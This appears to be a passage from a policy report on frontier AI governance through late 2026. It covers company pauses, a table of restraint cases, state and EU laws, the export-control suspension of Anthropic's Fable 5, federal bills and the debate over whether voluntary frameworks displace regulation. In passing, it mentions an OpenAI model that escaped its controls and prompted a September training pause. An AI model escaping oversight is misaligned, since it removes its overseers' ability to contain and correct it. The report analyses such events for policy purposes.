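Anthropic's pause on general release covers only some of its frontier models, and the company will lift it once its systems for detecting misuse have improved. It had released new versions of Fable and Mythos as recently as 9 November.

Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require Anthropic to do any of this. The company had removed its general pause commitment in February, and the delays that are still mandatory apply only under conditions it has not said it meets. Amodei denied that a security incident, or a credible fear of one, had prompted the decision. ABC News, in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), and other outlets reported the decision in the same week as his call for legislation, and the incidents at several companies had made caution more popular.

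*Same Song, New Ticker* questions whether the delay amounts to much. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see the new one, and the company decides when it has made enough progress. Anthropic had also already told investors that it had recently put off pretraining a new model by more than a month. It did so in its S-1, the document it filed with American regulators on 26 October before selling shares to the public. The announcement was therefore less new than the headlines suggested. But a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk, which makes it likelier that the delay is real, and this is the best outside evidence for the voluntary pause even though the law behind it has nothing to do with AI safety.

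In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz writes that the company sometimes does the right thing despite a near-term disadvantage, sometimes does not, and is sometimes forced to act by circumstances in ways that are not obvious. The company may have chosen the November delay despite the disadvantage, or circumstances may have forced it.

### Where the restraint came from

| Case | What the company held back | For how long | Main source of the restraint |
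|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Nothing, but it added ASL-3 safeguards | No known delay | Framework |
| Claude Mythos, 2026 | Release | February to June | Company's choice, by Amodei's account |
| OpenAI's training, August 2026 | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release, and its largest planned run | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | Incident and framework together |
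| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Full cyber abilities, except for a small group | No end date | Framework |
| OpenAI's training, September 2026 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | Incident |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Release | No new date | Internal standard outside the framework, perhaps with outside pressure |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Pretraining, and general release of some other models | At least six weeks for pretraining | Company's choice, after months of incidents elsewhere |

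In the two cases where a framework was the main reason a company acted, it changed the conditions of a release. The longer or more expensive stops came from incidents or from decisions the frameworks did not require. The frameworks may still have contributed by building up the staff, the tests and the habit of asking whether a model was safe, without which the companies might not have stopped at all. That seems likely for OpenAI in August, when its own threshold for cyber abilities helped set off the alarm. It seems less likely for the September pause, since almost any company whose model had just escaped its controls would have stopped to find out why.

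No public authority ordered the restraint in any of these seven cases, although the US government forced a suspension of Anthropic models on another occasion. The companies therefore also chose when each restraint ended. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, three weeks before METR and Redwood published weaknesses that they had been unable to confirm were fixed.

### How the cases came to light

A failure usually becomes public only after somebody outside the company suffers harm or asks a question. Hugging Face noticed an intruder in its own systems. Google disclosed its May incident after a newspaper inquired, and employees told reporters about the shortened tests. Cutting a safety test from months to days injures nobody at the time, so the public would probably never have heard about it without those employees. The press has identified only a few of the more than 100 organisations that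 OpenAI contacted.

Good conduct is even harder to see. If a review group sends a model back for more work three months before launch, the company has no launch to cancel and nothing to announce. The public tends to learn of restraint only when a company wants to advertise it or cannot conceal it, as with Anthropic's delay and the missing GPT-6.1 Astra.

These cases can't be used to work out how often the companies keep their promises, or to rank them, because that would require a record of every time a threshold came into play, including the uneventful ones, and at present only the companies have that record. Google DeepMind has the fewest cases, which could reflect better compliance, more secrecy or less attention from reporters. Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 4 are still strong evidence that a framework can affect what a company ships, and the attack on Hugging Face shows that having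 a framework is not enough to keep a dangerous test contained.

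## Which of the 2023 measures became law

Seven of the eight measures from the 2023 papers now exist, at least in part, in laws written for advanced AI models. The exception is the licence, which would require a developer to get permission before it trains or releases a frontier model. By December 2026 no legislature in the European Union, Britain or the United States had passed a law requiring one.

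Four laws contain nearly all of the 2023 measures that were enacted. The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers many kinds of AI and includes a chapter on general-purpose models. Three American state laws cover only the most advanced models: California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025; New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed that December; and Illinois's SB 315, which legislators passed in 2026.

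In the table, "in force" means a law already requires roughly what the papers described. "Partly" means a law covers only some of the measure, lets the developer decide most of the content, or has not taken effect yet.

| Measure | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Jointly written standards | In force | Absent | Absent | Absent |
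| 2. Registration, reporting and whistleblower protection | In force | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| 3. Supervisory authority with penalties | In force | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| 4. Licence to deploy or develop | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| 5. Risk assessment before deployment | In force | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| 6. Outside scrutiny | Partly | Absent | Absent | Partly |
| 7. Deployment rules tied to risk | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
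| 8. Monitoring after release | In force | Partly | Partly | Partly |

New York's duties start on 1 January 2027, so its column describes a law that does not yet bind anyone. Columns for US federal law and British law would have "absent" in every row. Some entries are judgement calls. For example, a stricter reader could mark the EU's standards as "partly", because companies may choose whether to sign the code that contains them.

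### The American order of 2023

The first of the measures to take effect in the United States was part of President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued on 30 October 2023, within four months of the regulation paper. The order required companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations, the figure the paper gave as an example, to tell the Department of Commerce about their training plans, their protection of the model's weights and their red-teaming results.

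The order covered only part of measure 2. It gave nobody the power to refuse a release, and it required no outside audit, since the companies reported on their own tests. It set no penalties of its own but relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law under which someone who wilfully withholds required information faces a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

President Trump revoked the order, including its reporting duty, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Department of Commerce had proposed a rule for quarterly reports but had not finished it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that American state bills still largely follow the order's threshold and that EU negotiators had used it as a benchmark.

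### The European Union and Britain

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then.

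The European law presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold the regulation paper gave as an example. The Commission can also designate smaller models, which partly addresses the paper's concern about fixed thresholds. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above the American threshold of 10^26 operations in May 2026 and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. The European threshold therefore covers about eighteen. Both counts are probably too low, since companies rarely publish how much computation they used. All three models above 10^26 came from xAI or OpenAI, and none came from Anthropic or Google.

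The Act is vague about how to meet these duties. Independent experts filled in the detail in a Code of Practice, with input from companies, academics and civil society groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. This is the closest any government has come to the standard-writing process that Anderljung and colleagues listed first. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't must show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

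The Code's safety chapter requires a framework much like the ones the companies already had, and a report to the Commission's AI Office on each model. It also requires outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators. According to CSIS, companies complained that this went beyond the Act, which allows internal evaluation. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the Code's working groups, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework".

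Signatories must report serious incidents by deadlines that depend on the harm, as CSIS sets out:

- two days if critical infrastructure is badly disrupted;
- five days after a major breach of cybersecurity;
- ten days if someone dies;
- fifteen days for other harm, whether to people's health or fundamental rights, to property or to the environment.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules against providers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission cannot refuse a release in advance, so the EU has adopted supervision with penalties but not licensing. As of December 2026 the Commission had held these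 powers for four months, which is too short a time to judge how firmly it will use them.

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit but has no comparable law. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and after it won, the new government said it would seek to legislate. By autumn 2026 it had not introduced a bill. The AI Security Institute still tests models only with the companies' agreement.

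### California's two attempts

SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, was probably the closest any American legislature has come to adopting the stricter parts of the regulation paper. It would have required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost of at least $100 million, to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut the model down completely, and hire an outside auditor every year. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were.

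The developer would have judged the risk first, and no authority would have approved releases. The state's attorney general could have sued the developer. For the most serious violations, the penalty would have been up to 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training computation, and up to 30 per cent for a repeat. If that computation cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

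Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that regulating only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues shared this doubt about computation thresholds, but they proposed defining the covered models differently. Newsom's objection applies more to the bill's threshold than to its duties. CSIS found that none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan contains the shutdown requirement.

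After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from experts, who in June 2025 recommended transparency, third-party evaluation and whistleblower protection. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, followed much of this advice and has applied since 1 January 2026. All developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may not punish employees who report serious dangers. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework.

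In July 2025, legislators added a requirement that developers hire a third-party evaluator, but they removed it from the final text, according to CSIS. Developers now only have to disclose whether they used one. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but the law gives no one the power to block a release.

Two other California bills from 2025 dealt with auditors. SB 813, which stalled, would have had the state approve private bodies to certify developers and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm from their models. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct, whatever kind of system they audited. It passed the Assembly but does not appear to have become law. Virginia and Connecticut have recently enacted versions of the SB 813 scheme, in which the government licenses a private "independent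 verification organisation" to check developers.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act became law without its strictest clauses. The final text omits an earlier version's requirements that developers hold back high-risk models and submit to outside evaluation, as well as the first draft's whistleblower protections. CSIS attributes the loss of the evaluation clause to fierce opposition. The law covers the same developers as California's framework requirement, those above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue.

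New York went further than California in two respects. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, and within 24 hours if somebody's life is in danger. The law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. It is the nearest American equivalent of the supervisory authority in the regulation paper, though it has no power to approve models. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

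Of the three state laws, only Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits. Each year an independent auditor must report on the developer and identify any failure to comply. Auditors who neglect their duties can also face penalties. CSIS worries that these penalties will discourage independent researchers from auditing, which is a real risk while there are so few of them, but auditors who faced no penalties could approve almost anything.

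The Illinois requirement writes into law a commitment that only Anthropic, among the three companies compared here, had made in its framework. The required audit mainly checks compliance, so it does not replace independent testing of the model before release. A pending Michigan bill, HB 4668, includes a similar requirement, but other states' bills have lost theirs at a late stage.

### How a framework becomes a legal duty

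The state laws make a company's framework binding but specify little of what it should contain. SB 53, for example, lists the subjects that a framework must cover, including how the developer sets capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects its model weights and how test results affect the decision to release. The developer decides what to write on each subject, publishes the framework and must then comply with it. If it doesn't, the attorney general can sue.

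The strength of the duty therefore depends on the developer's wording. Suppose one developer writes that outside testers will have four weeks with every new model, while another writes that it may use outside testers when it thinks they are warranted. Both then release a model after a week of internal testing. Only the first has broken the law, although the public is no safer with one model than the other.

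Under SB 53, a developer can also change its framework without anyone's consent. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. The law would not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its general pause commitment in February 2026. It would only have required an explanation, which Anthropic gave anyway.

The legally binding document can also be different from the company's well-known one. A company that writes a separate document for regulators, as OpenAI did with its Frontier Governance Framework, can keep its more ambitious promises in another text that prosecutors will not treat as its legal framework.

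In the first year of its safety framework, Anthropic ran some tests three days late and chose when to disclose it. Under SB 53, a similar lapse could be a violation, and an employee who reported a serious danger would have legal protection. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so companies have less freedom to exaggerate what they do. But a firm promise now carries a legal risk that a vague one does not, which gives companies a reason to promise less.

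The regulation paper's plan put best practices and common standards between a company's own document and a legal duty. The states skipped those steps. The EU did more of that work. Its Code also lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable, but it came out of a common drafting process, and the AI Office can challenge a company's decision.

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes the criticism most sharply, arguing that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. This is right about the American state laws but less fair to the AI Act, which requires providers to reduce systemic risks and lets the Commission act if they do not.

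| Instrument | Can anyone refuse a release in advance? | Outside audit or evaluation | Penalties | Compute threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation paper, 2023 | Yes, under the licensing option | Recommended | Fines, loss of licence | 10^26, as an example |
| US executive order, revoked 2025 | No | No | None in the order itself | 10^26 |
| EU AI Act and Code | No, but the Commission can have a model withdrawn | Required by the Code, with exceptions | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | 10^25, or designation |
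| SB 1047, vetoed | No, but the developer had to withhold a model that posed an unreasonable risk | Yearly | Up to 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | 10^26 and $100 million |
| SB 53 | No | Disclosure only | Up to $1 million per violation | 10^26, with fuller duties above $500 million in revenue |
| RAISE Act | No | Disclosure only | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | 10^26 and $500 million in revenue |
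| SB 315 | No | Yearly | For developers and auditors | Largely follows 10^26 |

A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could face an EU fine of up to $600 million, while a single violation in California would cost it at most $1 million, or 0.005 per cent of its revenue. Fines for several violations could add up, and a lawsuit brings bad publicity, but the Californian fine alone would hardly affect a decision about a major release.

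### The forced stop of June 2026

The United States has no licensing law for AI, but in June 2026 its government made Anthropic take two models off the market. The events began in April, when Anthropic restricted access to Mythos because the model could find software vulnerabilities by itself. The White House then briefly considered requiring a government review before release. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, described a process close to licensing, in which models would be released only "after they've been proven safe". The order Trump signed on 2 June established only a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access.

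Anthropic had shown the government its new models and worked with it on reducing their risks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received a letter from the government on 12 June, shortly after the models' release. The letter barred all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

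The letter came from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, and relied on export law. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies it as an "is informed" letter, with which the Department of Commerce can tell one company, confidentially, that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. Lutnick cited two legal grounds:

- Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, which allows the department to require a licence where an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.
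- A provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

Whether this is lawful depends largely on whether using a model counts as exporting it. American rules treat the release of technology or source code to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. But a person who sends Fable a question never sees its weights, architecture or code. Harvard Law Review notes that the Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown published on Mondaq, cites three of the department's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treat the remote use of cloud software as outside export controls.

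The government's best reply would probably be to point to distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. A user who copies a model's abilities this way does obtain some of the technology. However, the same rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code as an export, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. The military-intelligence rule is also a poor fit, because it concerns specific countries and Lutnick applied it to every foreigner in the world. Congress is considering a bill that would explicitly extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its sponsors doubt the department already has this power.

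On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Three days later Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5, but left the requirement for Fable 5 unchanged. In mid-July S&P Global (2026) described the controls as temporary, and by the autumn Anthropic was releasing new versions of both models.

In effect the letter was a licence requirement, but unlike the one in the regulation paper, it came after the release, applied to one company, and had no published standard that a developer could try to meet. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June what evidence he had used, whether other models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Jeffrey Kessler,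 who runs the department's export bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to.

Anthropic said it knew only of a narrow technique for bypassing Fable's safeguards, and that the technique had exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find. The government did not publish its evidence. According to Mayer Brown, press reports traced the order to a warning from another American company that researchers could bypass the safeguards and reach the model's full hacking abilities. If the warning was accurate, the danger was of the kind the regulation paper described. If Anthropic was right, applying the same standard across the industry would have stopped nearly every new model.

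*The Fable Fiasco*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, describes the letter as the compulsory approval scheme that the June order had disclaimed. It also suggests that the government was singling out a company it disliked, since in February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military and surveillance uses. The suspicion is understandable, but the government also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, and OpenAI first released the model to a small group of approved partners. This was a request, whereas Anthropic received an order. *License to model* (2026), from the law firm HSF Kramer, asks how voluntary the new review scheme can be when a company that took part in such a review still faced export controls.

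In their 2024 article, Anderljung and colleagues said it was unclear how the American government could stop the release of a dangerous model. The Fable case shows one way, at least until a court rules on the legal argument. It also shows that even without a licensing law, companies may not be free to release what they like, and may face a decision with no criteria, deadline or clear appeal.

### What Congress and the White House have proposed

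The federal government has had only slightly more success in opposing state AI laws than in replacing them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national standard that would override them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of this is a statute.

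The best-developed bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, began as a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a framework, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violating the safety requirements. In exchange, states could not regulate AI model development for three years. Advocacy groups attacked this clause, and Americans for Responsible Innovation said it would turn a minimum level of protection into a maximum.

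The draft went beyond SB 53 on audits. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, would license verification organisations. These would check whether a developer followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. The state laws leave out the second check. The proposal would license only the auditors.

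Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. It covers developers training models above 10^26 operations and keeps the verification organisations. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, a very large developer would have to give its verifier access to unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could then issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The developer would get a hearing and could go to court. Penalties could reach $10 million per violation per day.

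Of the pending federal bills with a published text, this one covers most of the 2023 measures. It would create an authority with penalties, require outside scrutiny and give the power that Lutnick improvised in June a proper legal basis. It is still weaker than a licence, which would require the developer to make its case before release. Under the bill, a model could go on sale unless the Secretary intervened, and the government would have to show an imminent danger. It also matters a great deal whether a verifier's finding that a framework is inadequate would have consequences outside an emergency, since most weak frameworks will not involve an imminent catastrophe.

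In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz have been negotiating an AI bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that their draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court, and override state AI laws. This could come closer than the House bill to letting the government refuse a model's release in advance. But the report relies on unnamed aides and people close to the talks. By mid-September, the senators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should test the models.

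Some members of Congress want to go much further. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also lists a planned bill from Representative Ted Lieu that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems that cause certain catastrophes. The states abandoned a similar shutdown power after SB 1047.

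The White House chose another voluntary agreement. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on "super intelligence" (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). It commits the companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. On the eight measures, it adds at most a promise of outside scrutiny, and it has the same legal status as the promises Biden obtained in July 2023.

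Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November, which changed who will write the next bill. They took at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. More than half of voters in an exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would override only weaker state laws. According to Lau and colleagues, she may go ahead without Obernolte, and the new version would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors.

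H.R. 9925 had not moved past its House committees by early September, and it will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027 unless the current one passes it first. A stricter successor would probably get through the House more easily than the original. It would still need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and then either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto (290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate). The Democrats would need Republican support at each of these later stages, and losing Obernolte would make that support harder to find. Keith (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, that the states were still legislating without a comprehensive federal law.

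## Whether the frameworks held back binding rules

The laws that governments have passed are not enough to show whether the frameworks slowed legislators down, gave them a text to copy or made little difference. The evidence has to come from economic theory, what the companies asked legislators to do, and the reasons legislators gave.

### Three accounts and their predictions

The displacement account holds that companies regulate themselves to reduce the demand for law, while the stepping-stone account holds that their practices become drafts of it. The politics-decided account attributes the outcome to elections, competition with China and lobbying, and holds that legislators would have done much the same if no company had ever published a framework.

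| Account | What companies would do | What lawmakers would say | What the laws would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Promise more when a law looks likely, and cite their promises when they oppose it | Voluntary measures are enough for now | Few, late or weak wherever companies have frameworks |
| Stepping stone | Support laws close to their own practice | Some companies already do this, so all of them should | Like the frameworks at first, and stricter later |
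| Politics decided | Lobby according to their commercial interests | Reasons that have little to do with frameworks | Different in places that share the same companies and frameworks |

Some of these predictions overlap. A company that backs a mild law may want its own practice to spread, or it may want to prevent a stricter law.

### How self-regulation can head off a law

The displacement account draws on a theory from the economics of pollution. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, treated politics as a market that consumers can enter at a cost. Their model has three steps:

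1. Companies decide how far to cut pollution voluntarily.
2. Consumers see the result and decide whether to pay the cost of organising a political campaign.
3. If they organise, both sides lobby, and the outcome is a compulsory standard.

Companies can foresee the later steps when they take the first. Suppose a law would be worth 100 to consumers and campaigning for it would cost them 30, leaving a net gain of 70. If companies voluntarily make cuts worth 70 to consumers, a law would add only 30, which the cost of the campaign would cancel out, so consumers have no reason to organise. Companies will make these cuts if doing so costs them less than the law and the lobbying would.

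An established firm usually deters a rival by making entry less profitable. In this model, the companies deter consumers from pushing for binding rules by making them better off, because people who already have most of what they want would gain little from the rules.

The weaker the threat of a campaign, the less companies need to offer. If organising cost 80 instead of 30, cuts worth 20 would be enough, and if it cost more than 100, the companies would not need to offer anything. In the original example, consumers end up with 70 whether they campaign or not, so displacing regulation saves the companies money without hurting consumers. Evidence that the frameworks displaced regulation would therefore not be enough to show that the public lost by it.

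Maxwell and colleagues tested part of the theory on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. Companies released less where the threat grew. This supports the claim that companies restrain themselves when they fear a law, but the fall in pollution does not by itself show that a law would have followed without it.

The theory fits frontier AI less well in two ways, both of which make displacement more harmful. First, consumers in the model can see what they are getting, while much of the evidence about an AI company's safeguards stays inside the company. If the safeguards are worth 40 but the public believes they are worth 70, people will not campaign, and they will be 30 worse off than if they had campaigned. Second, a company can withdraw a voluntary measure once the threat of regulation has passed, and by then a new campaign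 may cost more than the first one would have.

The companies' behaviour partly matches the theory's prediction that voluntary effort falls as the threat of regulation recedes. Anthropic gave the turn against regulation as one reason for its February 2026 rewrite of its safety framework, which removed its general pause commitment. In autumn 2026, with Congress and voters more worried about AI, the companies offered embedded evaluators and Anthropic delayed its next model. But other explanations fit just as well, including Anthropic's collective-action argument and the incidents of that summer.

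Companies may also restrain themselves for reasons other than avoiding a law. In a study of voluntary pollution cuts, Innes and Sam (2008) listed several, including avoiding future lawsuits, preventing boycotts and encouraging stricter standards that "raise rivals' costs", which is almost the opposite of displacing regulation. A company that already pays for testing and audits loses little if a law requires them, while its less careful competitors lose more. So a company's support for regulation is weak evidence of public spirit, and its opposition is weak evidence that its framework was insincere.

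### Practice first, law later

The best-known statement of the stepping-stone account is the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), by Holden Karnofsky. He helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, where his wife is president. Under an if-then commitment, a developer must have certain safeguards in place if its model has a certain dangerous capability, and must delay deployment or development if they are not. Karnofsky thought people who disagreed about how soon AI would become dangerous could still agree on such a rule, because it requires little of developers until a model reaches the capability.

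Voluntary adoption was meant to test the rule before governments enforced it. Karnofsky sketched a timetable from September 2024:

- over the next one to two years, more institutions would publish commitments, and companies would learn which tests and safeguards were practical;
- after that, formal industry standards and third-party audits would become more important;
- perhaps as soon as two years from the start, policymakers could write regulations based on the commitments that had worked.

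He did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and he thought governments should eventually regulate developers more strictly than developers would regulate themselves. Anderljung and colleagues had likewise expected self-regulation to prepare the way for formal rules, not replace them.

Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written during the Paris summit of February 2025, adds that voluntary practices can gain some legal force without a new statute. When a court decides whether a company was negligent, it often looks at what similar companies do. If most leading developers test for dangerous capabilities, a developer that skips the tests may find it harder to defend itself after an accident. The practice has this force only after somebody has suffered harm and sued.

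Wildeford also explained why the usual path from company practice to law might fail for AI. Aviation had decades to make that transition, while AI systems can go from guessing at random to outperforming people on a task within two or three years. Companies can also drop a promise when competition makes keeping it expensive. He cited Google, which pledged in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance and removed the pledge in 2025.

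The legal record fits the first part of Karnofsky's timetable better than the rest. California enacted a framework requirement in September 2025, only a year after he wrote, but before the standards and audits he expected to come first. The state laws still let developers write most of their own duties, which could be an early step toward stricter law or as far as legislators go.

### When politics has already blocked a law

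Governments can also turn to voluntary agreements because they are unable to pass a law. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon 2000) models a government that uses agreements with polluters because political opposition has already made a pollution tax impossible, whereas economists had often described such agreements as a cheap way to pre-empt inefficient regulation. In Lyon's model the agreement is weaker than a tax, but abolishing it would not bring the tax any closer.

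This describes Washington in July 2023 fairly well. President Biden obtained the companies' promises while Republicans controlled the House, so he had little prospect of passing a demanding law. Still, on 8 September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published an outline for a law under which an independent body would license developers of advanced models. Anthropic published its first framework eleven days later.

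The outline never became law, but the frameworks did not satisfy its sponsors. In September 2025 the sponsors introduced a bill that would require developers to put advanced systems through a federal evaluation programme before deploying them. If the frameworks weakened support for licensing, they must have done so among other members of Congress.

Politics offers a simpler explanation than the frameworks for what happened in those two years. Trump won the 2024 election and revoked Biden's order, and according to CSIS, his administration made winning the AI race against China the aim of its policy. Companies and investors also spent heavily on politics. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that opposed strict state rules. In February 2026 Anthropic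 gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. Companies that expected their frameworks to settle the question of binding rules would have had less reason to spend so much.

Accidents can matter more than any of this. Wildeford notes that Pennsylvania passed its first dam safety law after the Austin Dam collapsed in 1911 and killed 78 people. The abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model led the White House to consider a mandatory review before release, more than two years after the first company frameworks appeared.

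### The dispute of October 2023

Within weeks of Anthropic's first policy, people working on AI safety were arguing over whether company frameworks would displace binding rules. *RSPs are pauses done right* (Hubinger, 2023), written by an Anthropic employee, defended responsible scaling policies (RSPs), METR and Anthropic's name for such frameworks. Hubinger welcomed activists' pressure for a pause in AI development but thought they lacked a coherent policy. He saw good RSPs as a concrete proposal and a necessary first step.

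Paul Christiano, who had also helped refine and promote responsible scaling policies, addressed the law more explicitly in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He thought that even an early policy like Anthropic's reduced risk, because it made protective measures urgent and made a pause more likely if they were not ready. He did not regard voluntary policies as a substitute for regulation, since not every company would adopt them. He expected the policies to make effective regulation more likely, and wrote that he would have significant reservations if he thought the opposite.

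Siméon Campos, the founder of SaferAI, thought the policies were likely to do harm by default. His *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023) compared them with ISO 31000, an international standard for managing risk. Under such a standard, an organisation first decides how much risk it will accept, in both likelihood and severity, and then shows that it has stayed below that level. Anthropic had not set a level. It called some risks of accidents "speculative" without saying how unlikely they were. By contrast, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reactor designs with an estimated core damage frequency of no more than once in 10,000 years.

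Campos also objected to the name. He thought "responsible scaling" would mislead people if a policy might allow even a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, and he proposed "Voluntary Safety Commitments" instead. Each company would state that its commitments could not be shown to be sufficient and should not become public policy, and would point to a separate document setting out the rules it thought governments should adopt.

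Campos thought the policies contained some good principles, and Christiano wanted regulation, so the two sides agreed on more than the titles of their posts suggest. They disagreed mainly about whether politicians would treat the policies as a foundation or as proof that the problem was under control. Campos's version of displacement is also more worrying than the economists' version. In the economists' pollution model, the public doesn't campaign because it has most of what it wants. Campos feared that policymakers would relax because they wrongly believed that somebody had dealt with the risk.

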